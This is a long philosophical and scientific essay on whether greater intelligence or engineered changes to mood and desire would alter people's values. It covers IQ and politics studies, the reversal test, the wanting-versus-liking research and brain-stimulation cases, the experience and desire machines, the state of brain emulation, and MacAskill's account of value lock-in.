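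Within a family, a person who scored one standard deviation higher in IQ (roughly 15 points) was on average 0.26 standard deviations further left in politics. This is a small difference. If the average politics of two groups differed by that amount, and opinions in both followed bell curves with the same spread, about 40 per cent of the higher-scoring group would still be to the right of the other group's average. Adjusting for education and income lowered the estimate only slightly, to 0.23, but it was then no longer statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

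Siblings can still have different friends, teachers and illnesses, so the researchers also used polygenic scores for performance on intelligence tests. These scores add up the small estimated effects of many genetic variants. Chance determines which of her parents' variants a child inherits, so once researchers account for the parents' scores, the child's own score works rather like random assignment in a trial.

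By this method, an increase of one standard deviation in IQ moved people 0.54 standard deviations to the left, about twice the sibling estimate. This is probably an overestimate, because the study had only about a 40 per cent chance of detecting an effect of 0.3, and when a small study finds a significant effect, its estimate of the size tends to be too high.

Chance assigns the genes rather than intelligence itself, so a variant that raises test scores might also change someone's politics by making her more open to new ideas. The genetic scores also came from studies that compared people in different families. If clever people tend to have children with liberals, the scores will also pick up some genes linked to liberal views. Fletcher, Wu and colleagues (2024) warn in *Interpreting polygenic score effects in sibling analysis* that comparing siblings' genetic scores generally fails to isolate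 direct genetic effects. Edwards and colleagues avoided that particular problem by using the parents' scores.

Their results are still some of the best evidence that intelligence affects political opinions. Edwards and colleagues say the results don't show that clever people's opinions are correct. Clever people may know more facts, but they may also be better at working out which opinions are prestigious.

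### Before and after college

Isen, Ludeke and colleagues followed 2,769 young people in Minnesota and measured their attitudes at 17, 24 and 29 (*Is Progressive Ideology on the Test?*, 2024). Petrova reports that the questions covered topics such as obscenity, religious authority and strict parenting (*Intelligence predicts progressive views, but only after college*, 2026). At 17, the more intelligent teenagers were no less traditional than the others. Those who went to college then became less traditional, and the most intelligent of them changed most. Among those who never went, intelligence made no measurable difference to how their views changed.

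If intelligence alone led people to reject traditional morality, some of the intelligent 17-year-olds should already have rejected it. Intelligence may instead make people better at absorbing the values they are taught, so a bright student at a strict seminary might become more traditional. But Isen and colleagues didn't assign anyone to college, and people who don't go often marry and have children earlier, which might also make them more traditional.

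Increases in the school-leaving age come closer to an experiment, because researchers can compare people born just before and just after the cut-off. Charlotte Cavaillé and John Marshall did this for several western European countries and found that extra schooling made people less opposed to immigration. Marshall had earlier found that an extra year of school made British people more likely to vote Conservative, perhaps because it raised their incomes. Schooling can improve people's reasoning, but it also gives them new friends, teachers and jobs, so these comparisons can't isolate the effect of intelligence.

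Students' existing beliefs also matter. *College and the "Culture War"* compares American graduates in the humanities and social sciences with people from similar homes without higher education. Among those with conservative parents, the graduates were not significantly more progressive about morality. *Cognitive ability and ideology join forces in the culture war* reports that people with higher cognitive ability gave more support to moral policies that had the advantage in argument, and that this effect was strongest among extreme liberals. Hume would expect something like this, since an argument about fairness is unlikely to persuade someone who doesn't care about fairness.

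### Making one person cleverer

Suppose a plumber of 40 takes a safe drug that raises his IQ by 15 points. Even if intelligence caused every difference that Deary and Edwards found, we couldn't use their figures to predict what he would come to believe. Over twenty years, a bright child has different classrooms, friends and jobs from a less bright one. The plumber would gain the extra ability without those experiences, and when his loyalties were already settled. If everyone else took the drug too, he wouldn't become cleverer relative to his neighbours, so any effect of standing out would disappear.

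Some experiments have briefly impaired people's thinking. *Do Smarter People Have More Conservative Economic Attitudes?* (Jedinger and Burger, 2022) cites research suggesting that alcohol, time pressure and having too much to think about push people towards conservative views. But alcohol does much more than impair reasoning, so what people say after drinking may not be what they value.

A drug can also influence people's moral choices without making them more intelligent. In an experiment published in 2015, Molly Crockett and her colleagues let volunteers earn money in exchange for electric shocks, either to themselves or to a stranger. A single dose of citalopram, an antidepressant that isn't thought to raise intelligence, made people willing to give up more money to prevent the shocks. The experiment doesn't show whether making people more intelligent would also change their moral choices.

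Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu worry about people who become cleverer while their morals stay the same. Modern technology already lets a few people do enormous harm, and greater intelligence could give more people that power. The modest average shifts in the attitude studies are little reassurance, because one clever person who wants to spread a disease can do such harm. Persson and Savulescu therefore want moral enhancement, such as a way to make people care as much about strangers as about those close to them.

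### Growing away from what one loves

The philosopher Nicholas Agar has nearly the opposite worry, that people would stop caring about what they value now. Davies (2017) sets out and assesses Agar's argument in *Enhancement and the Conservative Bias*. Agar accepts moderate improvements but objects to radical cognitive enhancement, which would take someone far beyond the human range.

Suppose a woman has such an enhancement and her husband doesn't. The films and conversations they used to share may now be too simple for her, and she may come to relate to him as adults relate to children. If he has the enhancement too, Agar thinks their interests will probably develop in different directions. She might not mind growing apart, and might find someone who suits her better. But Agar thinks she has a strong reason to refuse the enhancement while she still loves her husband. He compares her to someone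 invited to become one of the pod people in *Invasion of the Body Snatchers*, emotionless aliens who replace human beings. The pod people are satisfied, and Agar doesn't say their lives are objectively bad, but he thinks a human would be wrong to join them.

Agar bases this argument on values that humans share as a species. Davies thinks it works better as an argument about what a particular person cares about. A young radical may dread becoming a ruthless capitalist like her father, even though she would still be human. Someone who doesn't much like who she is, or who cares little about relationships, has less reason to turn the enhancement down.

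Davies also doubts some of Agar's predictions. A woman who has outgrown Bach will probably still love music, so a couple who are both enhanced could go on sharing music. If only one partner is enhanced, they could still enjoy food, travel and sex together. Some couples stay close even when one partner develops dementia, though Davies admits the comparison is imperfect. He concludes that Agar has found a real reason to refuse enhancement, but that large enough benefits could outweigh it.

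Davies suggests that even a gradual change can be a loss, though it might seem less of one. In the example, a young couple, deeply in love, go into politics. Over the years their marriage becomes a convenience that looks good to voters, and neither of them regrets it. If they had foreseen this at the start, they would have had a strong reason to avoid it.

Agar adds that there might be no good place to stop enhancing. Children also lose interests they once loved, which he finds a bit tragic, but their interests eventually become fairly stable in adulthood. If every further enhancement is an improvement, an enhanced person might never settle down. Davies answers by imagining an endless beach that gets slightly better the further people walk. Most people would walk for a while, find a pleasant spot and sit down, even though the next spot would be slightly nicer.

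### A mind nobody has had

Paul argues that someone facing a transformative experience lacks the information to choose rationally by her own values. Lyreskog and McKeown (2022), in *On the (Non‑)Rationality of Human Enhancement and Transhumanism*, apply this argument to radical enhancement, and they don't need to show that anything valuable would be lost. They imagine a game show contestant who picks between two boxes, one orange and fluffy and the other purple and shiny, to win as much money as possible. She has plenty of information, but none of it helps unless someone tells her how colour or fluffiness relates to the prize. They think that someone considering a radical enhancement is in a similar position.

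Pettigrew replied to Paul that a prospective parent can average other parents' answers. The first person offered an IQ of 500 couldn't do this, because nobody has ever had one and there would be no answers to average.

Later people would have some accounts from those who went first. Lyreskog and McKeown reply that astronauts still find it transforming to see the Earth from space, however many earlier astronauts have described it. But the descriptions are still useful. Many astronauts came back feeling a deeper loyalty to the Earth, while Buzz Aldrin found afterwards that no goal seemed worth pursuing and struggled with alcoholism. A trainee who knows this has some idea of the risk, even though she can't imagine the view.

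The conclusion covers only radical enhancements, including the more extreme kinds of moral enhancement that Persson and Savulescu propose. It allows other reasons for choosing one, such as curiosity about new states of mind or a wish to fit in with friends who have already changed. Lyreskog and McKeown don't want to ban these enhancements, since people are also free to have children without knowing what it will be like. They suggest that people should make such decisions with more support from others. They also think refusing is easier to justify than accepting, because a person already knows her present life and her own values.

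### The reversal test

People often favour what they already have, even when they have no good reason to. Bostrom and Ord (2006), in *The Reversal Test*, describe a survey of two groups of Californian electricity customers, one with a much more reliable supply than the other. Researchers offered both groups the same six combinations of price and reliability. About 60 per cent of the customers with reliable power chose what they already had, and only 6 per cent chose the cheaper, less reliable service. In the other group, 58 per cent chose their own unreliable service and 6 per cent chose the reliable one.

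Bostrom and Ord suspect that the same bias affects opinions about intelligence. Some people think that making everyone more intelligent, even safely, would do more harm than good, because people would get bored, compete harder or invent worse weapons. Bostrom and Ord ask them whether making everyone slightly less intelligent would be good. Almost nobody thinks so, but anyone who objects to both changes must believe that intelligence is now at a peak, where a small move in either direction makes things worse. Most points on a scale aren't peaks, so it would be a remarkable coincidence if we were at one. If the objectors can't explain why we are, they are probably just attached to the present level.

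Sometimes there is a good reason to keep a trait as it is. Making everyone four inches taller would bring few benefits, and our clothes, cars and doorways would no longer fit. Bostrom and Ord don't think a similar argument works for intelligence. Schools would have to change what they teach, but only once, while the benefits would last. Evolution might have found the best level of intelligence for having children on the savanna, but that needn't be the best level for living well in a modern city. The effects we can't predict could also be good as well as bad. If a group of *Australopithecus*, early relatives of ours, had been deciding whether to become as clever as we are, they couldn't have foreseen poetry or science.

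Bostrom and Ord add a second test, in which a poison gets into the water supply and will cause everyone mild brain damage. Doctors have a safe gene therapy that permanently raises intelligence by just enough to cancel the damage, so everyone takes it. Years later, the poison begins to disappear, and people will become cleverer than they have ever been. Nobody would add more poison to prevent this. The result is the same as if people had taken the therapy when the water was clean, so taking it then should be good too.

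### When the change also affects the judge

The reversal test assumes that we can measure the results of both changes on the same scale. That is reasonable when asking whether society would cure more diseases or have less poverty, since people would presumably care about those things at any of the levels of intelligence being compared. It is less reasonable for the woman deciding whether to outgrow her husband, since the change might alter how much she cares about the marriage.

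A woman came to love her husband, her books and her friends with the intelligence she has now, so they naturally suit it. If she objects to becoming either more or less intelligent, she isn't necessarily biased. Bostrom and Ord could call replacing these attachments a transition cost, which she would bear only once. Agar would say that she can't replace a marriage in this way, even if she would be happy with the replacement.

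This doesn't make every enhancement a mistake. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each ten points of IQ brings her benefits worth 3 by her present values, and that she loses touch with what she loves slowly at first and then faster. If *n* is the number of ten-point steps, the result is worth

*V*(*n*) = 3*n* − *n*²

Going down one step scores −4, and going up one scores 2. She isn't at a peak, so the test correctly supports a small increase. But going up three steps scores 0, and going up four scores −4. Bostrom and Ord accept that their test is less decisive for very large changes, but they give a different reason, that a wide range is more likely to contain a peak.

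She could also reach the fourth step gradually. Suppose that after each step she comes to love things that suit her new mind, and judges the next step by what she now loves. Each step then scores 2 again, so she always has reason to continue, and she ends up somewhere her original values gave her reason not to go.

In a footnote, Bostrom and Ord imagine a series like this, with one poisoning after another, each followed by the therapy and a recovery, until people are far more intelligent than they are today. They ask at which point anyone should have refused. In the invented example, people never have reason to refuse by the values they hold at the time, but the people who started would still have reason to object to the end result. The poison story is also most convincing when the rise in intelligence is small. If the water were going to make everyone as clever within a week as Lyreskog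 and McKeown's person with an IQ of 500, a couple might reasonably want to slow the change down.

The woman could decide in advance to take one step and then stop, like the walkers on Davies's beach. The walkers' tastes don't change as they walk, but the woman would be deciding whether to stop with a mind that the first step had already changed, and she might no longer see why she had wanted to stop.

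## What if the change removes the wish to undo it?

People usually reconsider their lives when something bothers them. A man who is bored at work, for example, starts reading job adverts. Someone who came to regret changing her values would probably start reconsidering for the same reason. But if the change had made her content with whatever happened, nothing would prompt her to reconsider it, even if she could still reason well and the change were easy to reverse.

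Suppose a woman scores each month of her life and thinks seriously about changing something whenever a month scores below 4. Her bad months score 2 and her good ones 8. If a better job and a kinder landlord raise her bad months to 5, she stops thinking seriously about changes because she has less to put right. If a treatment instead adds 10 to every score, her bad months become 12s and she also stops, but she still has the old job and landlord.

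### Wanting, liking and approving

People mostly want what they like and approve of wanting it, but neuroscientists have found that wanting and liking can occur separately. *Pleasure systems in the brain* (Berridge and Kringelbach, 2015) explains how to use facial expressions to measure liking in animals that can't talk. Newborn babies lick their lips at a sweet taste and show disgust at a bitter one, and rats make similar faces. Researchers measure wanting by how hard an animal works for food and how much it eats.

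When researchers destroyed almost all the dopamine in the relevant parts of rats' brains, the rats stopped looking for food, but they still licked their lips when someone put sugar in their mouths. When researchers electrically stimulated the hypothalamus, rats ate at least four times as much as usual without seeming to like sweet tastes any more than before, and some of their facial expressions suggested disgust. The BBC's *The science of addiction* describes another of Berridge's experiments, in which rats with an activated dopamine system kept going back to sniff and touch a metal stick that gave them electric shocks.

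People show the same separation between wanting and pleasure. *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (Robinson and Berridge, 2024) describes cocaine users who could press one button for salt water and another for a dose of cocaine too small to feel. They said both buttons were worthless but pressed the cocaine button more. Parkinson's patients, who are short of dopamine, give milkshakes normal ratings even when they have become apathetic about getting one. Robinson and Berridge conclude that dopamine drives wanting, not pleasure. Pleasure seems to depend on much smaller brain areas called hedonic hotspots, which researchers are still mapping in rats, most recently in *Hedonic hotspot in rat olfactory tubercle* (2026).

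*Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* (2025) argues that people normally want things because they find them rewarding, and that wanting and liking separate mainly in illness or when something artificial interferes with dopamine. That caution is fair for everyday life, but redesigning a mind would also be artificial interference, so it could separate the two.

Approving of a craving is different from feeling it or enjoying the drug. Robinson and Berridge describe addicts who have intense urges to take a drug but sincerely want to quit. Their wish to quit gives them a reason to ask for help. If a treatment made them enjoy the drug more, they would have less reason to ask, and if it made them approve of the craving, they might have none.

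### What people did with the button

In the 1950s James Olds and Peter Milner found that rats would press a lever to send current into parts of their brains. Some of Olds's rats pressed up to 5,000 times an hour for 24 hours without a rest, according to a textbook published by Macmillan. Hungry rats often ignored food to keep pressing. Olds called these parts of the brain pleasure centres, but in his last publication he left open whether the rats had felt any pleasure.

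The psychiatrist Robert Heath gave similar buttons to patients in New Orleans. The best known is a young man called B-19, whom Heath was treating for depression and trying to make heterosexual. B-19 was in police custody for possessing marijuana when he agreed to take part. Scientific American's *Bizarre Brain-Implant Experiment Sought to “Cure” Homosexuality* quotes Heath's report that B-19 once stimulated himself 1,200 times in three hours and that he protested whenever anyone took the device away.

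Heath wrote that the current gave B-19 feelings of pleasure, alertness and warmth. Berridge and Kringelbach doubt that the pleasure was strong, because Heath never quoted him as saying it felt good. They think the current mainly made him want things, including sex and more current. The BBC goes further and says he didn't seem to enjoy it at all, which is hard to reconcile with Heath's report. Nobody can ask him now, but Heath had concluded from two earlier patients, in *Electrical Self-Stimulation of the Brain in Man*, that people will press a button for current very often for reasons other than pleasure. A man with narcolepsy, described in HedWeb's *Toward a Psychocivilized Society*, said his favourite button made him feel good, as if he were approaching an orgasm, but he never reached it and often felt impatient and anxious.

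The clearest case of wanting without approval comes from *Compulsive thalamic self-stimulation* (Portenoy et al., 1986), which describes a 48-year-old woman with an electrode implanted in her thalamus to relieve chronic pain. She discovered that it also produced erotic sensations. At her worst she stimulated herself all day, neglected her family and hygiene, and developed an ulcer on the finger she used to turn the dial. She tampered with the device to get more current, although it disturbed her heartbeat. At times she begged others to limit her access, then soon demanded the device back. Mind Hacks' *Erotic self-stimulation and brain implants* (2008) quotes the report at length.

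This woman did sometimes wish to stop, but never for long enough. If the current had also made her calm about her finger and her family, she might never have begged anyone for help, and a visitor might have thought she was doing better.

A more recent patient seems to have felt real pleasure. He was a 33-year-old German man who, like the Johnny Cash fan, had electrodes in his nucleus accumbens to treat severe obsessive-compulsive disorder and anxiety. Nautilus' *Can You Overdose on Happiness?* describes how the neurologist Matthis Synofzik tried different voltages after a battery change and asked him to rate his happiness and anxiety out of 10. At 1 volt his happiness was about 2 and his anxiety 8. At 4 volts his happiness was 10 and his anxiety had gone. At 5 volts he felt "fantastic but a bit too much", and his anxiety rose to 7.

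They agreed on 3 volts, which left him at roughly normal levels of both. The next day he asked to be made a little happier before going home. Synofzik refused, saying that people need room for natural changes of mood. The patient gave in, came to a few check-ups and then stopped coming.

Synofzik, Thomas Schlaepfer and Joseph Fins discussed the case in their 2012 paper *How Happy Is Too Happy?* They argued that doctors needn't raise the current above a therapeutic level just because a patient asks, just as they don't let patients set their own pacemakers. Nautilus objects that few people understand heart rhythms, but everyone is an expert on their own mood. Synofzik and his colleagues didn't think it was necessarily unethical to use stimulation to make people happier. They were more worried about the cost and the lack of evidence that it would help them.

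The man's request deserves more weight than the vampires' praise of being vampires. He made it at 3 volts, when he was neither ecstatic nor miserable, and he had tried the alternatives the day before. He could still tell that 5 volts was too much. His judgement might have been less reliable after a month at 4 volts, because he would have had to notice problems such as unpaid bills while feeling no anxiety.

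Other patients can't feel the current. Berridge and Kringelbach describe a man who noticed no change when doctors stimulated his nucleus accumbens, but remarked that he was in Cologne and planned to visit its cathedral, which he had never seen. He went the day after the operation. A woman suddenly wanted to take up bowling again after 12 years. These wishes were harmless, and the patients may well have had them anyway. But someone who can't feel a change happening has one less clue that it caused a new wish.

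### Pearce's gradients of bliss

The British philosopher David Pearce wants to use biotechnology to abolish suffering in humans and other animals, a programme he set out in *The Hedonistic Imperative* in 1995. He wants people to live on what he calls gradients of bliss, rather than behave like Olds's rats. Their worst moments would feel better than the best moments of most lives today, but some things would still feel better than others.

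Pearce argues that pain and pleasure guide behaviour through the differences between them. Someone can leave a good party for a better one without having been miserable at the first. In the invented example, the treatment raised the woman's bad months from 2 to 12 and her good months from 8 to 18, so the gap is still 6. If she now reviews her life whenever a month scores below 14, she will do so in the same months as before.

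This is a good answer if two conditions hold. First, she has to start reacting to 12 as she used to react to 2, and the treatment alone might not cause that. Second, the treatment has to preserve the gap between her good and bad months. If it raised her bad months to 18 and left her good ones at 18, she couldn't tell them apart by how they felt. Research on dopamine gives Pearce some support. It suggests that the drive to pursue things is partly separate from how pleasant they are, so engineers might be able to raise one without changing the other. But that research mostly concerns sugar, drugs and a few minutes of stimulation, so we can't infer from it how people would behave after decades of bliss.

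Grief is a harder problem for Pearce. If the woman's brother died, she might feel slightly less wonderful than usual for a year. Pearce can say she would still have done everything possible to save her brother. Many people would think she ought to feel worse than she would if she loved him.

A few people already live with very little pain or anxiety. The best-known is Jo Cameron, a Scottish woman whose case Abdella Habib and colleagues reported in 2019. She has a deletion in a stretch of DNA called FAAH-OUT and a common variant in the neighbouring FAAH gene. Together these seem to raise her level of anandamide, a substance the body makes that acts on the same receptors as cannabis. She got the lowest possible scores on anxiety and depression questionnaires, and needed hardly any painkillers after a hand operation that is usually very painful.

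Cameron had worked, married and raised children, so a lack of pain and anxiety doesn't have to make someone passive. But she often burned herself without feeling it, and sometimes noticed only from the smell. One of her hips had badly degenerated before doctors found the damage, because it didn't hurt. She had never had much reason to ask whether she was unusual, and she didn't find out until she was in her sixties.

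This is encouraging for Pearce, but she is a single case, and researchers noticed her partly because she was doing so well. She was also born this way and had a lifetime to learn to look at her hands while cooking. An adult who took a drug with the same effect would have to learn to do this quickly, with less fear to remind her.

### The experience machine

Some philosophers have tested whether contentment is enough by imagining that it is guaranteed. In 1974 Robert Nozick described a machine that could give people any experiences they liked, such as writing a great novel or making a friend, while they floated in a tank believing it was real. Nozick thought most people would refuse to plug in, and that this showed they cared about more than how their lives felt.

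Felipe De Brigard suspected that people were just attached to the lives they had. In a study published in 2010, he asked people to imagine learning that they were already in such a machine and could stay or return to reality. Almost nine in ten chose to stay when told that they were really prisoners, a little under half when told nothing about their real lives, and about half when told that they were really multimillionaire artists in Monaco. If people cared only about being in touch with reality, nearly all of them would have left.

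Dan Weijers tried to remove this attachment. He asked about a stranger who had unknowingly spent half his life in a machine and half outside it, and now had to choose one permanently. People were divided fairly evenly, though most had refused Nozick's original offer. Nozick's case is therefore weaker evidence against hedonism, the view that only pleasure and suffering make a life go well or badly, than philosophers used to think. It doesn't follow that the machine life is just as good, since people who are attached to their present lives are often attached to real children and real work.

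In Nozick's experience machine thought experiment, users come out every two years to choose their next experiences, and they still have their old values when they do. Someone who still wanted real friends could then decide to stay out. A machine that also changed what its users wanted would remove that protection, because they might no longer care whether their friends were real.

### The replacement pill and the desire machine

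Richard Arneson imagines being happily married to Sam, close to his friends and devoted to philosophy and mountain biking. Someone offers him a pill that would remove all these attachments and make him want only casual sex, religious sermons, mindless work and television. In this example, taking the pill would make him happier over his lifetime, and more of his desires would be satisfied. He wouldn't miss Sam or be deceived about anything.

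The philosophy paper *The Desire Machine* describes an extreme case, in which a machine performs minor brain surgery that makes people want everything that actually happens. They go back to their ordinary lives and are never frustrated again, but they also lose any reason to change anything and become lethargic. People often adapt their preferences a little when their options shrink, but the machine would adapt their preferences completely and at once.

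Someone who had undergone the operation couldn't tell anyone whether to reverse it, because she would want whatever her doctors did, whether they left her alone or operated again.

The main theories of well-being disagree about which of these offers to accept:

| Theory | Experience machine | Replacement pill | Desire machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonism | Enter | Take it | Enter |
| Desire theory, using present desires | Stay out | Refuse | Stay out |
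| Desire theory, using later desires | Stay out | Take it | Enter |
| Objective theories | Usually stay out | Depends on the new life | Stay out |

The table covers the case where each offer would bring more pleasure and the person wants real friends and real achievements, which the experience machine can't provide.

Desire theories say that a life goes well when the person gets what she wants, so they have to specify which desires count. Counting only present desires protects Arneson's marriage, but it also implies that a child who wants to be an astronaut should never give up that wish. Counting later desires allows people to grow up, but as Pettigrew warned, it also favours desires that are trivial to satisfy. In *The Desire Machine*, a desire to do woodwork is therefore better than a desire to visit Mars, and the best desires are for things that have already happened.

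A possible solution is to accept only new desires that fit with a person's existing ones. The paper objects that most adults' desires aren't a coherent extension of what they wanted at five, and that Stalin's wish to send his enemies to Siberia fit his other wishes. Even if coherence gave someone a reason to stay out of the machine, life inside it would still count as better for her, because more of her desires would be satisfied.

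The paper's own solution is to give satisfied desires more weight when their objects are more worth wanting:

*W* = *f*₁ + *f*₂ + … + *f*ₙ

Here *W* is well-being, *n* is the number of satisfied desires, and each *f* is how fitting a desire is. Wanting an injustice to happen would have a low *f*. But the machine makes people want everything that happens, so *n* is enormous. For example, if 50 satisfied desires at 0.8 add up to 40, 10,000 at 0.01 add up to 100. Many of the new desires would also be perfectly fitting, such as wanting every patient who recovers to recover. To imply that people should stay out of the machine, the theory would have to give bad desires negative weights, or limit how much well-being someone can get from wanting things she has nothing to do with.

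Objective theories avoid this because they treat friendship, knowledge or achievement as good for people whether or not they want it. They can easily explain what is wrong with a life of lethargic approval, but their implications for the pill are less clear. If it had made Arneson love a different husband and a different science, these theories might imply no loss at all, even though Sam would still be alone.

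### Who is wronged?

Suppose a whole town freely takes a treatment like this, and afterwards nobody suffers or objects. Anyone who thinks the town has made a mistake should be able to say who is worse off, but it is hard to find anyone. The townspeople agreed to it beforehand and are delighted with it now. Sam has taken the pill too, and doesn't miss anyone. People in the next town, who refused the treatment, still have depression and chronic pain, and they complain about it.

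One reply is that the treatment harms the people who took it by leaving their old desires unsatisfied. On this view, we have reason to satisfy the desires people already have, but no reason to create new ones just to satisfy them. The usual comparison is with killing a happy man and replacing him with a happier one. Just as the second man's happiness doesn't make up for the first man's death, Arneson's new love of television doesn't make up for losing Sam. This reply is persuasive when someone forces the pill on Arneson, but weaker when he chooses it, because he may have cared more about being happy than about any of the things he gave up.

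People can also be worse off without knowing it. If a solicitor steals a woman's inheritance and she never hears about it, he has wronged her even though she has no complaint. But she would object if she found out, whereas the townspeople know what they did and don't object.

When a treatment only relieves suffering, this defence is very hard to rebut. A person with severe depression gives up nothing valuable by losing the despair, and her friends can't reasonably ask her to keep it in case it proves useful.

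A treatment that removes all dissatisfaction is different, because other people sometimes depend on our being dissatisfied. Cameron felt fine while her hip wore out, but she could still want it repaired once a doctor told her about it. A father who had used the desire machine would want his daughter's fever treated only if someone happened to be treating it. He would be content either way, but he would wrong his daughter, who hasn't used the machine.

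## What would follow if a mind could edit its values exactly?

The desire machine is imaginary, and the real ways of changing what people want are imprecise. A surgeon can't cut out one desire and leave everything else alone, and a drug that helps a man move can also give him an urge to gamble. Someone whose mind ran as software might be able to make more exact changes, perhaps deleting her envy of her sister while keeping her ambition.

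### How far brain emulation has got

Uploading means running a person's mind as software copied from their brain. The main proposal for doing this is whole brain emulation, which *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) distinguishes from simulation. A simulation only has to behave like the original, while an emulation also has to reproduce the brain processes that cause the behaviour. A language model trained on a woman's diary would be a simulation. It could imitate her style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood memory that wasn't in the diary, it would probably make one up. An emulation of her brain would either have the memory or report that it didn't. The diary model could repeat that she hated waste, but it wouldn't contain whatever might one day have led her to stop hating it.

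To emulate a brain, researchers would first record how its neurons behave while it is alive. After the brain died, they would preserve it with chemicals, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph each slice with an electron microscope. Software would trace the neurons from slice to slice, and people would correct its mistakes. The result would be a connectome, a map of the brain's wiring. The researchers would then build a computer model from the map and the recordings, and connect the model to a simulated body.

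So far researchers have complete connectomes only for small animals, such as a roundworm with 302 neurons. In September 2026 Google Research and the American research centre Janelia published a map of a male fruit fly's central nervous system, with more than 166,000 neurons. IlSoftware.it's *La mappa del cervello di una mosca ora fa girare DOOM* reports that programmers soon used it to play the video game Doom, though they had to choose themselves which neurons would fire the gun.

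The largest piece of human brain mapped in this detail is about a cubic millimetre, or 0.00007 per cent of the whole. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, people have fully checked only 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons. Images of an entire human brain would fill at least two billion one-terabyte drives. As of 2025, nobody had recorded 90 per cent of the individual neurons in any animal's brain at the same time.

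Computers are closer to being ready. In 2024 researchers at Fudan University in China simulated 86 billion neurons, about as many as a human brain has. The model ran at 1/120 of normal speed, according to Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*. But the researchers had guessed the wiring from an MRI scan, which can't show single cells. According to a review led by Ruohan Zhang at the University of Warwick, described in The Brighter Side's *Creating a digital copy of the human brain faces a bigger problem*, the main barrier to copying a particular person's brain is measuring it.

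Stanford University announced a different approach in November 2026. Its researchers plan to collect about 14,000 hours of brain scans from roughly 100 people over five years and train an AI model on them, according to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026). The scans won't map the wiring either, so the result will probably be closer to the diary model than to an emulation.

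The best-known claim of success came in March 2026, when the head of a company called Eon Systems wrote online, "We've uploaded a fruit fly", after the company released a video of a virtual fly walking, cleaning itself and feeding. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) explains that the company had connected an existing model of about 140,000 simplified neurons to an existing virtual body. The body came with software that could already make it walk, and the brain model mainly controlled when it walked, turned, groomed or fed. *No, we haven’t uploaded a fly yet* points out that a few simple rules would have produced much the same video: groom if there is dust, feed if there is sugar, and otherwise walk forward.

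Eon Systems also acknowledges that its model largely leaves out learning, hormones and internal states such as hunger. These help determine whether a real fly looks for food or ignores it, so almost nothing in the virtual fly corresponds to a change in what a fly wants.

According to the Asimov Press essay, today's readers may live to see a human brain running on a computer, probably within the next few decades. One reason is that brain mapping is getting cheaper. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust estimated that mapping a mouse brain would take up to 17 years and cost billions of dollars, mostly to pay people to correct the tracing. The essay suggests that new methods could do it in about five years for $100 million. But even a complete map may not be enough, because researchers still can't work out how neurons behave from their wiring alone.

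### Copying a mind and changing it

An upload would be a program and a file recording the state of someone's brain. An operator could duplicate the file, stop the program and start it again a century later, or save the upload's state on Monday and restore it on Friday. None of this would require understanding how the mind worked, just as someone can copy a spreadsheet without understanding its formulas.

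Editing an uploaded mind exactly is harder than copying it. To remove a woman's envy and nothing else, an editor would have to know which connections the envy depended on and what else depended on them. Her envy and her ambition might share so many connections that nobody could change one without the other. Uploads might therefore be easy to copy long before anyone could edit them exactly. Until then, people could experiment by altering a copy, running it and seeing what it wanted. But each failed experiment might be a person, and if the woman kept whichever copy was most pleased with its new values, she would be selecting only for how much a copy approved of its own values.

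Philosophers also disagree about whether an upload would be the same person. The word suggests that it would. As *No, we haven’t uploaded a fly yet* observes, when someone uploads a photo, the file on the computer is the photo. The copy must at least come from a particular individual. According to Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded*, Eon's fly is only a generic model if it doesn't carry the memories of any one fly.

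Suppose the copy is perfect. One view is that a person survives wherever her memories and character continue, so she wakes up in the computer. Another is that she is a living animal, and she died before the slicing began. The first view is harder to defend if a technician starts two uploads from the same scan. They can't both be her, because they are two people and she was one, and neither has a better claim than the other. Derek Parfit thought that identity isn't what matters in such cases, and that having two such successors could be about as good as surviving.

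Whichever view was right, the upload would remember agreeing to the scan and feel as if it had survived, so its testimony couldn't settle the dispute.

If the upload is the woman herself, an edit would be a choice about her own future values, like the one Pettigrew's Aneri faces when she thinks about joining the police. If the upload is someone new, the woman would be deciding what another person will care about, and her consent can't stand in for theirs.

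### Choosing exactly what to believe and want

In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill considers what people might do with "strong self-modification", the ability to choose precisely which beliefs and preferences to have. People can already influence these by changing their friends, what they read or which drugs they take, but only roughly. He thinks strong self-modification would be easiest for digital people, though advances in neuroscience might eventually make it possible for biological people too.

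One of his examples is a religious zealot who makes himself unshakeably certain that his religion is true. An ordinary believer might be 99 per cent sure. If he came across evidence that was 1,000 times as likely if his religion was false as if it was true, Bayes's rule would reduce his confidence to about 9 per cent. The zealot is 100 per cent sure, so the same rule would leave his confidence unchanged whatever he learned.

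Another example is a political extremist who gives himself a permanent preference for his party to show his loyalty. MacAskill suspects that moderate people might do something similar under social pressure. A community might expect its members to acquire an unshakeable abhorrence of any view it regarded as racist or communist. Today people can join in such condemnation and quietly change their minds later, but someone who had made the abhorrence permanent couldn't. If the community was wrong about which views were racist, its members could no longer find out from one another.

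An edit can also last because it includes a desire to keep it. Suppose a man gives himself the desire to obey a religious teacher, along with the desire to keep that desire. He hasn't made himself certain of anything, so he might later discover that the teacher is a fraud, and he may not be content. But even if he could reverse the edit in a minute, he wouldn't, because he would want to go on obeying. The woman who begged others to take away her brain stimulator at least wanted to stop some of the time.

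Even if people avoid permanent edits, the values they end up with could depend heavily on the values they started with, because they would judge each edit by the values the last one gave them. MacAskill worries about this mainly when the people editing themselves will hold power for a very long time.

### Lock-in

MacAskill takes his definition of lock-in from Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. A feature of the world becomes locked in at a particular time if its long-run outcome was notably uncertain beforehand and far fewer outcomes have a real chance of happening afterwards. Values become locked in globally when all powerful actors hold values from a much smaller range than before and are very unlikely to adopt values outside it.

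Under this definition, lock-in can occur even if change remains possible. A ruler who could give up power at any time but never will can still lock in a regime. The regime can also change a good deal, as long as the event has greatly narrowed where things will end up. The definition doesn't specify how much uncertainty is "notable", and MacAskill accepts that there is no sharp line between lock-in and other lasting effects.

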